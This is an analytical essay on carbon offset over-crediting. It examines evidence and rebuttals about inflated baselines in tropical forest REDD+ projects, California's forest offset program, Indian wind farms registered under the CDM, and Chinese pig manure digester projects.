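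They also objected to the satellite data, a dataset called Global Forest Change. Suppose the map detects a fraction R_d of real clearing and wrongly reports clearing on a fraction R_f of the forest still standing. In an area A where people cleared D hectares, the map shows

R_d·D + R_f·(A − D)

For two areas of equal size, the measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by (R_d − R_f). In the wet tropics, where R_d is 0.83 and R_f is 0.002, the map understates what a project saved by about 17%. In dry African woodland, one study estimated the rates at 0.19 and 0.08, so the map would understate the savings by 89%.

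Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the number of credits developers expected, which was higher than the number the projects issued, and had used too low a figure for the carbon saved per hectare. Correcting both errors raises the supported share of credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Also applying the wet-tropics correction for missed clearing would raise it to roughly 12%.

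The rebuttal gives good reason to distrust the estimates for individual projects, especially in the drier parts of Africa, but it doesn't show that the credits as a whole were valid. Errors in the controls could have made the estimated savings too low, though nobody has shown that they account for anything close to the missing 88%.

Verra has also replied that it doesn't issue credits based on developers' predictions. Auditors do verify the clearing inside a project afterwards, but the baseline was a prediction.

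### Twenty-eight baselines for four projects

To see how much difference the developer's choices could make, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) took four projects, each certified under a different methodology, and built seven alternative baselines for each from options that the four methodologies allow. The table shows total predicted clearing in hectares, from each project's start to a year between 2017 and 2020.

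| Project | Official baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1112, Brazil (VM0007) | 4,547 | 363 | 8,713 |
| 1396, Colombia (VM0006) | 8,735 | 931 | 3,166 |
| 934, DR Congo (VM0009) | 66,896 | 11,271 | 60,512 |
| 944, Peru (VM0015) | 26,528 | 3,092 | 77,943 |

On average, the highest alternative was more than 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 were below the official figure.

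The risk map alone could account for most of the spread. For the Brazilian project's first five years, VM0007 gave a baseline of 320 hectares with one mapping algorithm and 8,713 with another. In Peru, the first algorithm gave the higher baseline, 11,853 hectares against 2,843. Because neither algorithm gave the higher baseline in both countries, Verra couldn't have solved the problem by banning one, and a developer would have to try both to find out which paid better.

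The comparison with the official baselines is less reliable than the comparison among the alternatives, because West, Bomfim and Haya didn't have the developers' data. When they applied VM0006 to the Colombian project, which had used VM0006, they got only 13 to 14% of its official baseline for the first five years. Something other than the choice of methodology must explain that gap, perhaps different data or an unclear step in the instructions. For Project 934, they replaced the distant reference area, which the other methodologies wouldn't have accepted, with land around the project, and they had to estimate the official baseline from other figures. Carbon Market Watch, which had campaigned against the HFC-23 rules, funded the work.

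### Larger samples

Mitchard and colleagues had also complained that the 2023 study covered only 24 of 103 registered projects. In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic controls on 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects had met the emissions targets they reported, and the controls supported an estimated 13.2% of tradable credits. That share is higher than West and colleagues found, and close to the 10 to 12% that the rebuttal's corrections imply for the earlier sample.

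Some of the projects had several sites, making 66 units in all. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the paper's authors works, 21 units had significantly less clearing than their controls, while 11 had more. Most Colombian projects had claimed deforestation risks more than ten times the researchers' estimates.

Tang and colleagues found the best results in Brazil and Africa, while West and colleagues had found their best results in Peru and no evidence of avoided deforestation at their sites in three African countries. The two samples differ, but the contrast lends some support to an industry complaint that independent estimates depend on the method. It provides reasonable grounds for doubting any single project's figure, but weaker grounds for doubting that the credits were excessive overall, since both groups found that they were.

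Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations, including those by West and Tang. They covered 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020, and averaged the independent estimates for each project. By these averages, 36 projects reduced clearing and 8 had more clearing than their controls. Of the 42 projects with more than one estimate, 12 had statistically significant reductions and 32 had statistically significant over-crediting. These tests use the spread among each project's two to five estimates, so they mostly reflect how much the researchers disagreed.

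The evaluators are independent of the developers but not of each other. All six evaluations except Tang's share authors with the synthesis. Several members of the team also founded or oversee an initiative that promotes PACT, one of the matching methods they used, in credit markets.

Swinfield and colleagues give two over-crediting ratios. The mean across projects is 4.1 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0). The aggregate ratio, which is the total avoided deforestation the projects claimed divided by the total the independent estimates support, is 10.7 (interval 5.4 to 26.5).

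An invented example shows how the mean ratio and the aggregate ratio can differ so much. Project A claims to have saved 100 hectares but saved 50, a ratio of 2. Project B claims 1,000 but saved 100, a ratio of 10. Project C claims 500 but lost 50 more than its control area, so it has no meaningful ratio and is left out of the mean, which is 6. The aggregate includes C and counts B's larger claim in full, so it is 1,600 hectares claimed divided by 100 saved, or 16. The mean in the real data also leaves out the eight projects with negative estimates, so it understates the overclaiming.

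The largest issuers also raise the aggregate over-crediting figure. Without the nine largest, it was about 4.0. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru saved more forest than they claimed. A buyer's risk therefore depended heavily on which projects the credits came from.

A project can do worthwhile conservation and still sell ten times as many credits as it earned. In *Modest forest and welfare gains from initiatives for reduced emissions* (2024), Wunder, Montoya-Zumaeta and colleagues reviewed 32 quantitative studies of REDD+ projects and government programs. They found positive but moderate effects on forests, most of which didn't last.

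### Where the excess came from

For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues could map the reference areas from design documents and compare them with the projects. The reference areas were, on average, easier to reach and less forested. Project 958 in Peru had a reference area right next to it, but the mean travel time there was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of its evaluation period and 95% of the project at the start of its own. (One sentence in the paper describes the reference areas as having "lower exposure" to deforestation. The data and the paper's own discussion show that it was higher.)

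The similarity rules may have done little to stop projects from choosing reference areas that were easier to reach than the project itself. A reference area can cover nearly the same range of travel times as the project and still have most of its land near the low end of that range. For 82% of the 17 projects, the reference area also included places that were easier to reach than anywhere in the project.

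Swinfield and colleagues then tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the over-crediting. They started from the independent estimate of avoided clearing, made with the PACT matching method, and replaced its components one at a time until they reached the developers' claim. The figures are medians, in percent of the forest per year.

| Change to the calculation | Avoided clearing after the change | Share of the gap |
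|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | |
| Use developers' figures for clearing inside projects | 0.20 | +2% |
| Replace matched land with developers' reference areas | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjust for developers' maps showing less clearing | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use developers' forecasts (the certified claim) | 0.95 | +78% |

The choice of reference area accounts for 57% of the gap and forecasting for 78%. These shares total more than 100% because the adjustment between them is negative. The developers' maps generally showed less clearing than the satellite product the researchers used. If that was also true in the reference areas, the developers started from a lower historical rate, and their forecasts had to add more to reach the certified claim.

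That adjustment is an informed guess. Project documents didn't report clearing rates in the reference areas, so the researchers multiplied their own figures by 0.58, the median ratio between the two kinds of map inside the projects. Without this step, avoided clearing goes directly from 0.64 to 0.95, and forecasting accounts for about 40% of the gap instead of 78%. Forecasting's share is also whatever remains after the other steps, so it includes anything they missed.

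The 57% figure is also uncertain. Reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year and the matched land lost 0.41%, but with only 17 projects the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Most of the individual steps weren't significant either, although the overall gap between 0.18 and 0.95 was.

According to the paper's methods section, the researchers measured clearing in the reference areas during the historical reference period, but on the matched land during the project. If clearing fell across a region between those periods, part of the 57% is forecasting error, because the developer assumed that the old rate would continue. The decomposition is good evidence that both problems were large, but it can't show which was larger.

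### Satellite maps and hidden differences

Industry critics have argued that global satellite maps miss clearing that developers' locally trained maps detect, which would make the researchers' comparison areas look safer, and the projects less effective, than they were. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside 36 projects. The European Union's global map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers had reported 0.17%. When the researchers counted only long-lasting clearing and included degraded forest at the start, the difference was no longer significant, but the global map still didn't miss more clearing than the developers' maps did.

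This only partly answers Mitchard and colleagues. They had criticized Global Forest Change, which the 2023 study and Tang and colleagues both used, but the test concerned a different map and couldn't cover the reference areas. The 17-project comparison answers them better because it found over-crediting without using the map they criticized. It used the European map and pixel-by-pixel matching, an approach they had suggested might suit deforestation better, and the certified claims were still more than five times the independent estimate.

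A harder objection is that project and comparison areas may differ in ways no map shows, such as insecure land rights or a new local threat. If developers put their projects where they knew such threats were growing, a comparison with matched land elsewhere would understate how much deforestation the projects prevented. Researchers can't measure an unknown factor, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the findings.

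The idea goes back to the 1950s dispute over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a shared genetic tendency might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and others replied that smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Hardly anyone could think of a plausible cause that met this condition.

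Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues similarly tested how a hidden factor could have affected their estimates for 23 projects. Accessibility was the strongest factor they measured. They supposed that a hidden factor was as strongly related as accessibility to both project location and forest loss, after accounting for the other measured factors, and then repeated the test with a factor two and three times as strong. Each time, they assumed the hidden factor had made the project look less effective than it was.

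| Strength of the hidden factor | Projects still short of their claims (of 23) |
|---|---|
| No hidden factor | 18 |
| As strong as accessibility | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 6 |

The paper's title, which says such factors "cannot explain" over-crediting, is a little strong. A factor twice as powerful as accessibility could reconcile 15 of the 23 projects with their claims. But nobody has identified one, and it would have to favour the developers at many projects. Even a factor three times as strong would not reconcile the projects with the biggest discrepancies. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues also based the test on a method that gave the projects relatively large savings, which made the projects' claims easier to defend.

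Before any such adjustment, the 23 projects had claimed 3.9 times the estimated savings, about 123,000 hectares against 32,000. Two projects made nearly half of those claims. The test covers a small group of projects, mostly in the Americas, and it could understate the influence of a factor that interacts with others in complicated ways. The estimated savings would also be too high if the projects pushed clearing onto the comparison land, because that land would then lose more forest.

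### Evidence of bias and evidence of intent

The excess is too one-sided to be random forecast error. In the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, only 3 of 44 projects saved more than they claimed. A systematic bias raised the baselines, though it was not necessarily deliberate.

Conservationists tend to protect remote land that few people want to clear, whether or not anyone is selling credits. If a developer puts a project on such land and takes the expected deforestation rate from more accessible forest nearby, the baseline will be too high even if nobody intended it. Adverse selection would add to this bias. Developers might also have tried several permitted baseline options and kept the one that earned the most.

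The 2024 study shows that most of the alternatives were lower than the official baseline for four projects. Swinfield and colleagues cite it as showing that projects select methodologies with higher estimates, which is a somewhat different claim. The results also don't fit a simple account in which developers picked the highest number. In Brazil one permitted option would have nearly doubled the official baseline, and in Peru one would have nearly tripled it, so those developers either passed up many credits or never calculated those options. In Colombia and Congo the official baseline was above all seven alternatives, so choosing among those seven can't have produced it.

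Intent was easier to infer for the refrigerant plants, where waste rose and fell with the payments. A forest developer makes the important choices on paper, before Verra issues the first credit, and manipulation at that stage leaves no physical evidence in the forest. Proof would have to come from the developer's files, which might show that the developer redrew a reference area after a disappointing first forecast, or rejected an accurate risk map for a worse one that predicted more clearing inside the project. VM0007 and VM0015 required developers to make several maps, so some of the rejected ones may still exist. West, Bomfim and Haya want developers to disclose their baseline calculations in full, which would let outsiders look for such cases. Verra's replacement methodology, released in November 2023, takes the choice of reference area and risk map away from developers, but credits issued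 under the old methodologies were still on sale when the 2024 study appeared.

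## California forests credited against a regional average

If developers bias the baselines they choose, one remedy is for the regulator to set them instead. California's cap-and-trade program comes close to doing this. The state caps the total emissions of power plants, refineries and other large polluters, which must hold a permit for every tonne they emit. They can use offset credits instead of permits for a small share of their emissions, up to 6% from 2026 to 2030. Each credit lets a polluter emit a tonne on top of the cap, so a credit that represents no real reduction raises total emissions.

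The California Air Resources Board, which runs the state's offset program, had issued 258 million credits by August 2025, according to Haya's 2025 presentation, *California's Offset Program*. Forests anywhere in the United States can qualify, and they have earned most of the credits. Nearly all the forest credits go to "improved forest management", in which the owner of an existing forest promises to keep more carbon in it, usually by cutting fewer trees or cutting them later.

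### Credits on the first day

The baseline for these projects is an amount of carbon stored in trees, so a lower baseline means more credits. To set it, the owner models 100 years of logging and regrowth without credits and averages the carbon stock over that period. The modelled logging has to be legal and financially feasible, but the owner doesn't have to intend it. In one project's model, the stock falls from about 170 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre to about 100 within 25 years.

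The Board then applies a floor. The 100-year average may not fall below "common practice", which is the average stock of broadly similar forests in the same region, calculated from the US Forest Service's sample plots. Before deductions for leakage, measurement error and the shared buffer,

upfront credits per acre = initial stock − 100-year baseline average

The owner receives these credits after the first reporting period, on the theory that the trees would otherwise have been cut down. Paying early helps with the cost of surveys and rewards owners for protecting forests unusually rich in carbon. By September 2020, upfront credits made up about 63% of the credits in California's program.

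Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that 89% of projects had a baseline within 5% of the floor, with a median gap of zero. In one project's documents, the developer describes using an optimization method to bring the baseline as close to common practice as possible. Some owners might have logged that heavily or more, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have. In practice, the owner's century-long model made little difference, and the Board's regional average determined how many credits a project earned.

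### Averaging wet and dry forest

Suppose half of a region is wet coastal forest that typically holds 150 tonnes per acre and the other half is dry inland forest that typically holds 90, so the regional average is 120. An owner with 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest manages it as the neighbours do and plans to continue. The owner submits a model in which logging reduces the stock to 120 tonnes per acre, and receives 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 credits for existing trees that were under no particular threat.

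Another owner has 10,000 acres of dry forest and has built its stock up to 110 tonnes per acre through careful management. That is 20 tonnes more than similar land holds, but it is below the regional average of 120, so this owner gets no upfront credits. If the Board used a separate average for each type of forest, the first owner would get no credits and the second could get 200,000.

The regional average of 120 is accurate, but adverse selection means that mostly wet forest will enroll. Badgley and colleagues call the underlying mistake an ecological fallacy, the statistical term for drawing conclusions about an individual from the average of its group.

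The Southern Cascades region, which has more projects than any other, closely resembles the invented example. Its common practice figure for mixed conifer forest, 121.8 tonnes per acre, combines a wet western subregion averaging 150.5 with two drier ones averaging 120.6 and 100.6. An average forest in the western subregion therefore qualifies for almost 29 credits per acre, and most of the region's projects are there. The Board had said that merging subregions would not change an average by more than 10%, but the merged figure is 19% below the western one.

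Adverse selection would produce this clustering, but the clustering doesn't show that developers sought out the error. Large timber owners might simply hold more land in the wet west. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues write in *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), a summary of their work, that some of the results probably reflect deliberate strategies, but that their estimate doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

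### A new average for each project

To measure the error, Badgley and colleagues copied data by hand from each project's public reports, including its acreage, initial carbon, baseline and main tree species. They checked the data by recalculating the credits with the Board's formula, and their results matched the official totals almost exactly.

They then trained a classifier to assign each project to one of the Forest Service's forest types based on its mix of species. For each project, they averaged the carbon in sample plots of that type in the same region and used the result to correct the common practice figure. Finally, they recalculated the credits, assuming the owner would again have set the baseline at the floor.

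The analysis covered the 65 projects with enough data, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits. Its central estimate is that 30.0 million of these, or 29.4%, were excess (90% confidence interval 20.5 to 38.6 million), after subtracting the shortfall at projects that received too few. At the market price of $13.67 per credit, the excess credits were worth about $410 million. They also outnumbered the 24.6 million credits in the program's shared buffer.

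The implied over-crediting ratio is 102.1/72.1, or about 1.4. This is lower than the ratios of 4 to 11 for tropical projects, but it measures something narrower. The calculation changes only the floor and still assumes, as each owner claimed, that the forest would have been logged down to it. If an owner never planned to log, the remaining credits are excess too, but an owner who would have logged below the new floor deserved more credits than the recalculation allows. Badgley and colleagues present not having to estimate a counterfactual as a strength, and it is one for finding errors in the rule. But it also means that 30 million isn't an estimate of how many credits failed to represent real reductions.

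Project ACR189, in the Southern Cascades, shows how the errors arise. It is about half tanoak and a quarter Douglas fir. Tanoak forests in the region average 192.4 tonnes per acre and Douglas fir forests average 122.5, but the regional figure also includes ponderosa pine forests, which average 60.4. If the project were compared with forests like its own, it would earn about half as many credits.

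The most extreme case is CAR1183, a New Mexico project consisting mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The rules allowed it to enroll as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the Board's early tables gave a common practice of zero. It earned 4.4 million upfront credits, and Badgley and colleagues estimate that it should have earned none. It accounts for about 15% of the total excess, which in its case came from a wrong category and a zero in a table rather than from averaging. Without this project, about 26% of the remaining credits would still be excess.

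The recalculation can also err in the developers' favour. It lists three projects on California's northern coast as under-credited because the classifier labelled them tanoak forest, which holds less carbon there than the redwood and Douglas fir in the official comparison. Tanoak often takes over after loggers remove the more valuable conifers, but the conifers may grow back, in which case the official comparison was better and the projects weren't under-credited.

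### The Board's reply

In *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), the California Air Resources Board describes the study as a comparison with an alternative method, not an evaluation of the program. The board objects that the new averages rest on small samples with unknown uncertainty and that the choice of plots could be biased. It also says the study leaves out differences in site productivity and the legal and financial limits on logging that a project's baseline has to respect.

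The first objection is partly right, because matching by species leaves fewer plots. Even the Board's own average for one Alaskan category, which supports more than 9.5 million upfront credits, comes from only 79 plots. But fewer plots don't always make an average less certain, because forests of one type vary less. Badgley and colleagues had already published a confidence interval six months before the Board's reply. It covers sampling error but not mistakes by the classifier, which scored a median of 0.78 out of 1 at identifying forest types.

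The legal and financial limits don't help the Board's case, because restricting how much logging an owner can put in the baseline can only raise the baseline and reduce the credits. The limits seldom had much effect, since 89% of projects had baselines at or near the floor. The point about productive sites could change some individual estimates, but the Board didn't calculate by how much.

The two sides also disagree about what additionality means. In a letter reproduced in ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond*, the Board wrote of its baseline, "Any increase above that baseline is additional and creditable," and added that courts had upheld its method. Under this definition, a project that follows the rules can't be over-credited, regardless of what happens to the trees. This definition may settle who is legally entitled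 to credits, but it doesn't show how much carbon the program saved.

The Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group, offers a more substantial defence in *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?* (2021). It points out that a forest full of old trees won't necessarily stay that way, and cites the Pacific Lumber Company, which logged its redwoods much faster after a takeover in the 1980s. Some owners of carbon-rich forest would have cut it, and paying them not to could save a lot of carbon. But the rules don't require owners to show that their forest is at risk.

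CarbonPlan (2022), a non-profit research group where several of the study's authors worked, sent the Board a further reply. It wrote that the Board's staff had offered no quantitative criticism in the twenty months since first seeing the study. The staff had argued that developers can't cherry-pick land, because the floor accounts for carbon on the owner's surrounding property. CarbonPlan replied that its calculation already included that information. It also noted that the Pacific Forest Trust had developed projects in the program.

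The letter also quotes people in the industry. Zack Parisa, who runs a carbon offset company and used to advise developers in California's program, told reporters that he stopped because he saw people gaming it, including by cherry-picking land. Jim Hourdequin, the head of the timber company Lyme Timber, said publicly that the harvest reductions were "largely theoretical" on many enrolled properties. By his analysis, the rules would give his company more than twice the credits that its normal forestry justified. One project on its land even relied on the claim that heavy logging would occur where a conservation agreement already ruled it out. Early versions of the rules allowed this by exempting some projects from counting such agreements. These are only a few witnesses, but Hourdequin was speaking against his company's financial interest.

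### Whether owners logged less

Credits can also be tested without the baselines, by looking at the trees. Song, Aldy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects* for 62 projects in 13 states, from Minnesota to Maine. Of these projects, 34 sold credits into California's regulated market and 28 into the voluntary market. The Forest Service remeasures its sample plots every five or six years, and it gave the researchers their exact locations. The researchers matched 514 plots inside projects with 1,893 plots outside, using rainfall, temperature, soil, slope, forest type and whether the land was private.

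A typical project receives 85% of its credits in the first issuance in the regulated market, compared with 29% in the voluntary market, where most credits depend on later growth. The two markets also attracted different land. The table shows carbon in living trees above ground, in tonnes per hectare, over the five years before enrollment.

| Market | Project land | Matched land |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 58.9 | 50.3 |
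| Voluntary | 48.7 | 55.8 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Carbon on the regulated projects' land had been rising relative to the matched plots more than a decade before enrollment, and it did not rise further relative to them afterwards. On the voluntary projects' land, carbon had been falling relative to the matched plots and then rose sharply, though the data don't show that the gain lasted beyond five years. The rules that paid for existing stock were best for owners who had already let their trees grow. Owners who had logged heavily did better under the rules that paid for regrowth.

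The regulated projects reported an average baseline of 47.4 tonnes per hectare, which isn't significantly different from the 50.3 on matched land. So the regional averages in these states seem to have been roughly right for the kind of land that enrolled. Owners could still earn credits without changing anything, because their land already held more carbon than the average. More accurate averages would have fixed the problem in the Southern Cascades but wouldn't have prevented these credits.

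Song and colleagues also simulated typical projects and concluded that the regulated ones were not additional at all and that the voluntary ones received about 1.8 times the credits they had earned. I give these figures less weight than the plot measurements because the simulations depend on a model of tree growth and on assumptions about what the owners would otherwise have done.

Satellite studies, which cover more land, reach similar conclusions. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (Coffield, Vo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 37 projects in California with similar forests nearby. Two of the researchers wrote, in a summary quoted by CarbonPlan, that carbon was not increasing faster on project land than elsewhere and that timber companies were not logging less than before. *Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program* (Stapp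 and colleagues, 2023) found that project land had seen 28% less disturbance than the regional average since 1985. But when project land was compared with similar land outside the program, enrollment had not significantly reduced disturbance three or five years later.

The owners had already received most of their credits, often calculated from baselines that assumed heavy logging in the first decades. If those baselines had been realistic, similar land outside the program should have been losing carbon much faster than project land, and neither satellite study found that. However, five years is a short part of a 100-year commitment, and a project might prevent logging that would have come in its twentieth year. Failing to find a significant change also doesn't prove there was none.

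### Choosing the land instead of the baseline

California's rule stopped developers from picking a distant reference area, as some tropical projects had done, or claiming that they would have cleared the whole forest. But they could still decide which land to enroll, and they knew more about that land than the Board did. Under a standard baseline, developers can use this knowledge to earn credits by enrolling forests that naturally hold more carbon than the average, or whose owners have already decided not to log.

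Finer averages would remove some of these opportunities, but Badgley and colleagues acknowledge that some forests have too few comparable plots for a reliable average and might have to be excluded. They also suggest a general discount on credits to allow for expected adverse selection. Song and colleagues predict that strict business-as-usual baselines would solve the over-crediting but drive away so many owners that forests would store less additional carbon overall. Other programs have begun to update baselines over time using matched plots, which accounts for changing conditions, but owners can still choose whether to join.

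A 2025 law requires California to revise its rules by January 2029. A second law puts offsets under the cap from 2031, so using them will no longer raise the total emissions allowed. Haya notes that bad credits will then waste money without weakening the cap.

Better measurement could at first make the selection problem worse. Developers currently have to pay for ground surveys, which makes it unprofitable to search for small pockets of carbon-rich land. CarbonPlan warns that cheap aerial surveys would change this, and gives the example of tanoak growing along the boundary between the Northern California and Southern Cascades regions. Under the mixed conifer averages that Badgley and colleagues report, a stand holding 190 tonnes per acre would earn about 68 upfront credits per acre on the Southern Cascades side, where common practice is 121.8 tonnes, but none on the Northern California side,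 where it is about 205.

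## Wind farms and manure digesters that might have been built anyway

The baseline for a wind farm assumes that nobody would have built it without credits. That assumption is either true or false, whereas a forest baseline can be too high by a little or a lot. The developer typically multiplies the farm's output by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the power plants on the same grid, and gets one credit per tonne. A farm that generates 200,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid averaging 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour earns 180,000 credits. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, all 180,000 credits are excess.

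The refrigerant plants' incinerators earned only credits, but a wind farm also sells electricity, and a tank that captures gas from manure can supply a farm with power. Either project may pay for itself without credits, and the program has to work out whether it does.

### What a developer has to show

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the usual procedure. A project that is the first of its kind passes automatically. Otherwise, the developer lists the realistic alternatives, including the same project without credits, and removes any that break the law (unless the authorities systematically fail to enforce it). The developer must then show either that the project isn't financially attractive without credits, or that a barrier blocks it but leaves at least one alternative open. A project that fails the financial test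 can still pass the barrier test. Finally, if other people are already building similar projects, the developer must explain why this one is different.

The financial test often uses the internal rate of return, which is roughly the interest rate the investment earns over the project's life. A project passes if its return without the credits is below a benchmark. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million, earns $12.5 million a year from electricity after running costs, operates for 20 years, and faces a benchmark of 12%. Its return without credits is 10.9%. Credits worth another $1 million a year raise the return to 12.1%, so on paper the project needs them to reach the benchmark.

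But if the farm will actually earn $13.4 million a year from electricity, its return is just over 12% without credits. Understating income by only 7%, perhaps by assuming slightly weaker wind, would make a profitable farm look as if it needs credits. The developer must also show that the result holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, which makes such a narrow case harder to defend. However, the developer proposes the starting figures and can choose lower ones.

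The developer has the suppliers' quotes, the wind measurements and the loan terms, and only the developer knows what the company would do without credits. To limit the use of private opinion, the tool generally requires standard market figures instead of the developer's own profit expectations. That makes the analysis easier to check, but it shows whether a typical investor would have built the farm rather than whether this developer would have.

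Barriers are even harder to check. A 2017 draft of the Clean Development Mechanism's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality* lists barriers such as a lack of private capital because of the country's risks, a lack of trained workers, missing infrastructure and an unusually high risk of technical failure. Any of these can be real without being enough to stop the project. For example, a region may have no wind technicians, but the developer may already have planned to bring some in.

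### Indian wind farms better than their uncredited neighbours

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested additionality without knowing any wind farm's finances. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of which had registered with the CDM. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one from the same state and year that was no larger, no windier and no closer to a grid connection. If somebody built the unregistered farm without credits, the registered one should have been worth building without them too.

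One registered wind farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts and was finished in 2011. That year another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari without credits, although the site was three miles farther from the nearest substation and would produce about 5% less power per megawatt installed. Calel and colleagues therefore count Jangi as "blatantly inframarginal", an economists' term for a project that would clearly go ahead without a subsidy.

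They found 257 such farms, or 54% of those registered, which accounted for 52% of the credits, about 27 million tonnes. If buyers used all of those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by the same amount. The other registered farms could in theory have made up for this by helping the whole industry grow, but each of their credits would have had to represent 2.12 tonnes. That would mean they were responsible for about half of the wind capacity India built outside the CDM, which is hard to believe.

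Calel and colleagues call 52% a lower bound, because the method can flag a farm only if a worse one exists to compare it with. They also found 124 farms that developers built even though their CDM applications had failed. The method would have flagged only 43% of these, so it seems to miss more than half of the farms that go ahead without credits, although some owners may have started building in the hope of approval. The researchers couldn't link about 200 approved applications to any finished farm. If developers dropped those projects because they would have been unprofitable even with credits, a good measure of profitability should rank them low, and the method would have flagged only 6.8% of them.

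The most doubtful assumption is that a larger farm is always a better investment. When the researchers compared only farms of nearly equal capacity, the flagged group fell to 10% of farms and 2.5 million credits. Some of that drop occurred because few farms have such close matches, but most of the original flags clearly depended on differences in size. Larger farms spread their fixed planning costs over more turbines, but they also need much more capital. A company that could finance Surajbari by itself might have needed credits to finance a farm twelve times as big.

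Calel and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They assumed that without credits each flagged farm would have been only as big as the next-largest worse farm built without them, which reduces the excess to 8.3 million credits, about 16% of the total. This estimate is very cautious because it still treats every unflagged farm as fully additional. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks also contain evidence that developers had to secure loans before applying to the CDM, which suggests that lenders didn't need the credits to be approved first. But approval was so likely that a lender could reasonably have counted on it. From the comparison alone, a fair conclusion is that somewhere between 16% and 52% of the credits were excess, and the true share could well be higher.

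The researchers also compared the CDM with a lottery among the same farms. The lottery gave fewer credits to flagged farms than the CDM had in 996 of 1,000 draws. This result is less certain than the main one, because the lottery did better only 28% of the time under the cautious assumption about size.

One plausible reason the CDM might do worse than chance is that India's national authority judged applications by their contribution to sustainable development. This favours big farms in windy places, which are the most likely to pay for themselves. According to the cables, a senior official said publicly that the authority took the "project developer at his word" on additionality. The developers chose and paid the auditors, who then endorsed practically every application. The CDM's board approved more than 95% of the applications that reached it. It averaged about five decisions per working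 day overall and nearly 15 per working day in its busiest year.

Calel and colleagues extend their result to the whole CDM and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. They treat Indian wind power as a favourable case for the CDM because early studies had expected credits to help it a great deal. The estimate deserves little weight, however, because credits usually add little to what a wind farm earns from electricity, and projects with no other income, such as the incinerators, are more likely to depend on them.

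The tests can also miss growth in the rest of the company. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) found in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* that Chinese firms increased their emissions by 49% after starting a CDM project. They estimate that 35 percentage points of the increase arose because firms that were already going to grow were more likely to start projects, and that the other 14 came from growth the projects caused. This split depends on their model of how firms decide to invest. If the model is right, a project can cut emissions per unit of output as promised while helping the firm to produce and emit more.

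### Pig farms that left out their energy savings

Many pig farms flush manure into open ponds, where it rots without oxygen and releases methane. A developer can capture the gas by covering the pond or building a closed tank called a digester, then burn it for heat or electricity. The developer earns credits for the methane that no longer escapes. Developers proposed only 34 projects under the relevant CDM methodology between 2006 and 2021. About a hundred more appeared within the next three years, nearly all at Chinese pig farms. These newer projects sell their credits through Verra and a rival program called Gold Standard.

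In an April 2026 preprint, *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects*, Badgley and Chay checked the financial case for 74 of these Chinese projects. Both work at CarbonPlan, the non-profit that argued with California's regulator over forests. They found that 49 of the projects planned to use the gas for energy on the farm but left the savings out of the investment analysis. They then checked whether those savings would have covered the shortfall that the developer said only credits could fill.

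Project GLD11674, for example, covers eight farms in Guangdong. Its developer expected to earn 19.8 million yuan a year from selling fertilizer made from the manure, and stated that the project would be financially viable without credits if those sales were 17.46% higher, so the shortfall was about 3.5 million yuan a year. According to government statistics, electricity in the province cost 14.07 yuan per pig, or 12.9 million yuan for these farms, and the project's generators could supply all the electricity the farms needed. On these figures, the savings are more than three times the shortfall. Gold Standard has issued 701,764 credits to the project.

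By this test, 18 of the 74 projects were not additional. They are larger than average, with expected credits of 5.95 million a year, 31% of the total. Another 23 projects had too little published data to analyse. If all of those are additional, the non-additional share of credits falls to 22%.

The method uses the developer's own statement of how much money was missing, which avoids guessing what the farms would otherwise have done, but it still relies on a guess about how much they spend on energy. In a response reported in Dialogue Earth's *Doubts cast over pig farm methane credits in China*, Verra objected that provincial averages ignore differences between farms. This is a fair criticism of the verdicts on individual projects, nine of which changed category when Badgley and Chay reran the analysis with newer government data. The total barely changed (19 projects and 28% of the credits).

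A more serious problem is that the waste-treatment equipment uses electricity too. According to several projects' documents, the generators will supply this equipment first and the pig barns with whatever is left. No project reported the split. GLD11674 would still cover its shortfall if the barns got only a fifth of the power, but other projects may have smaller margins. Badgley and Chay acknowledge that they could be overestimating the savings.

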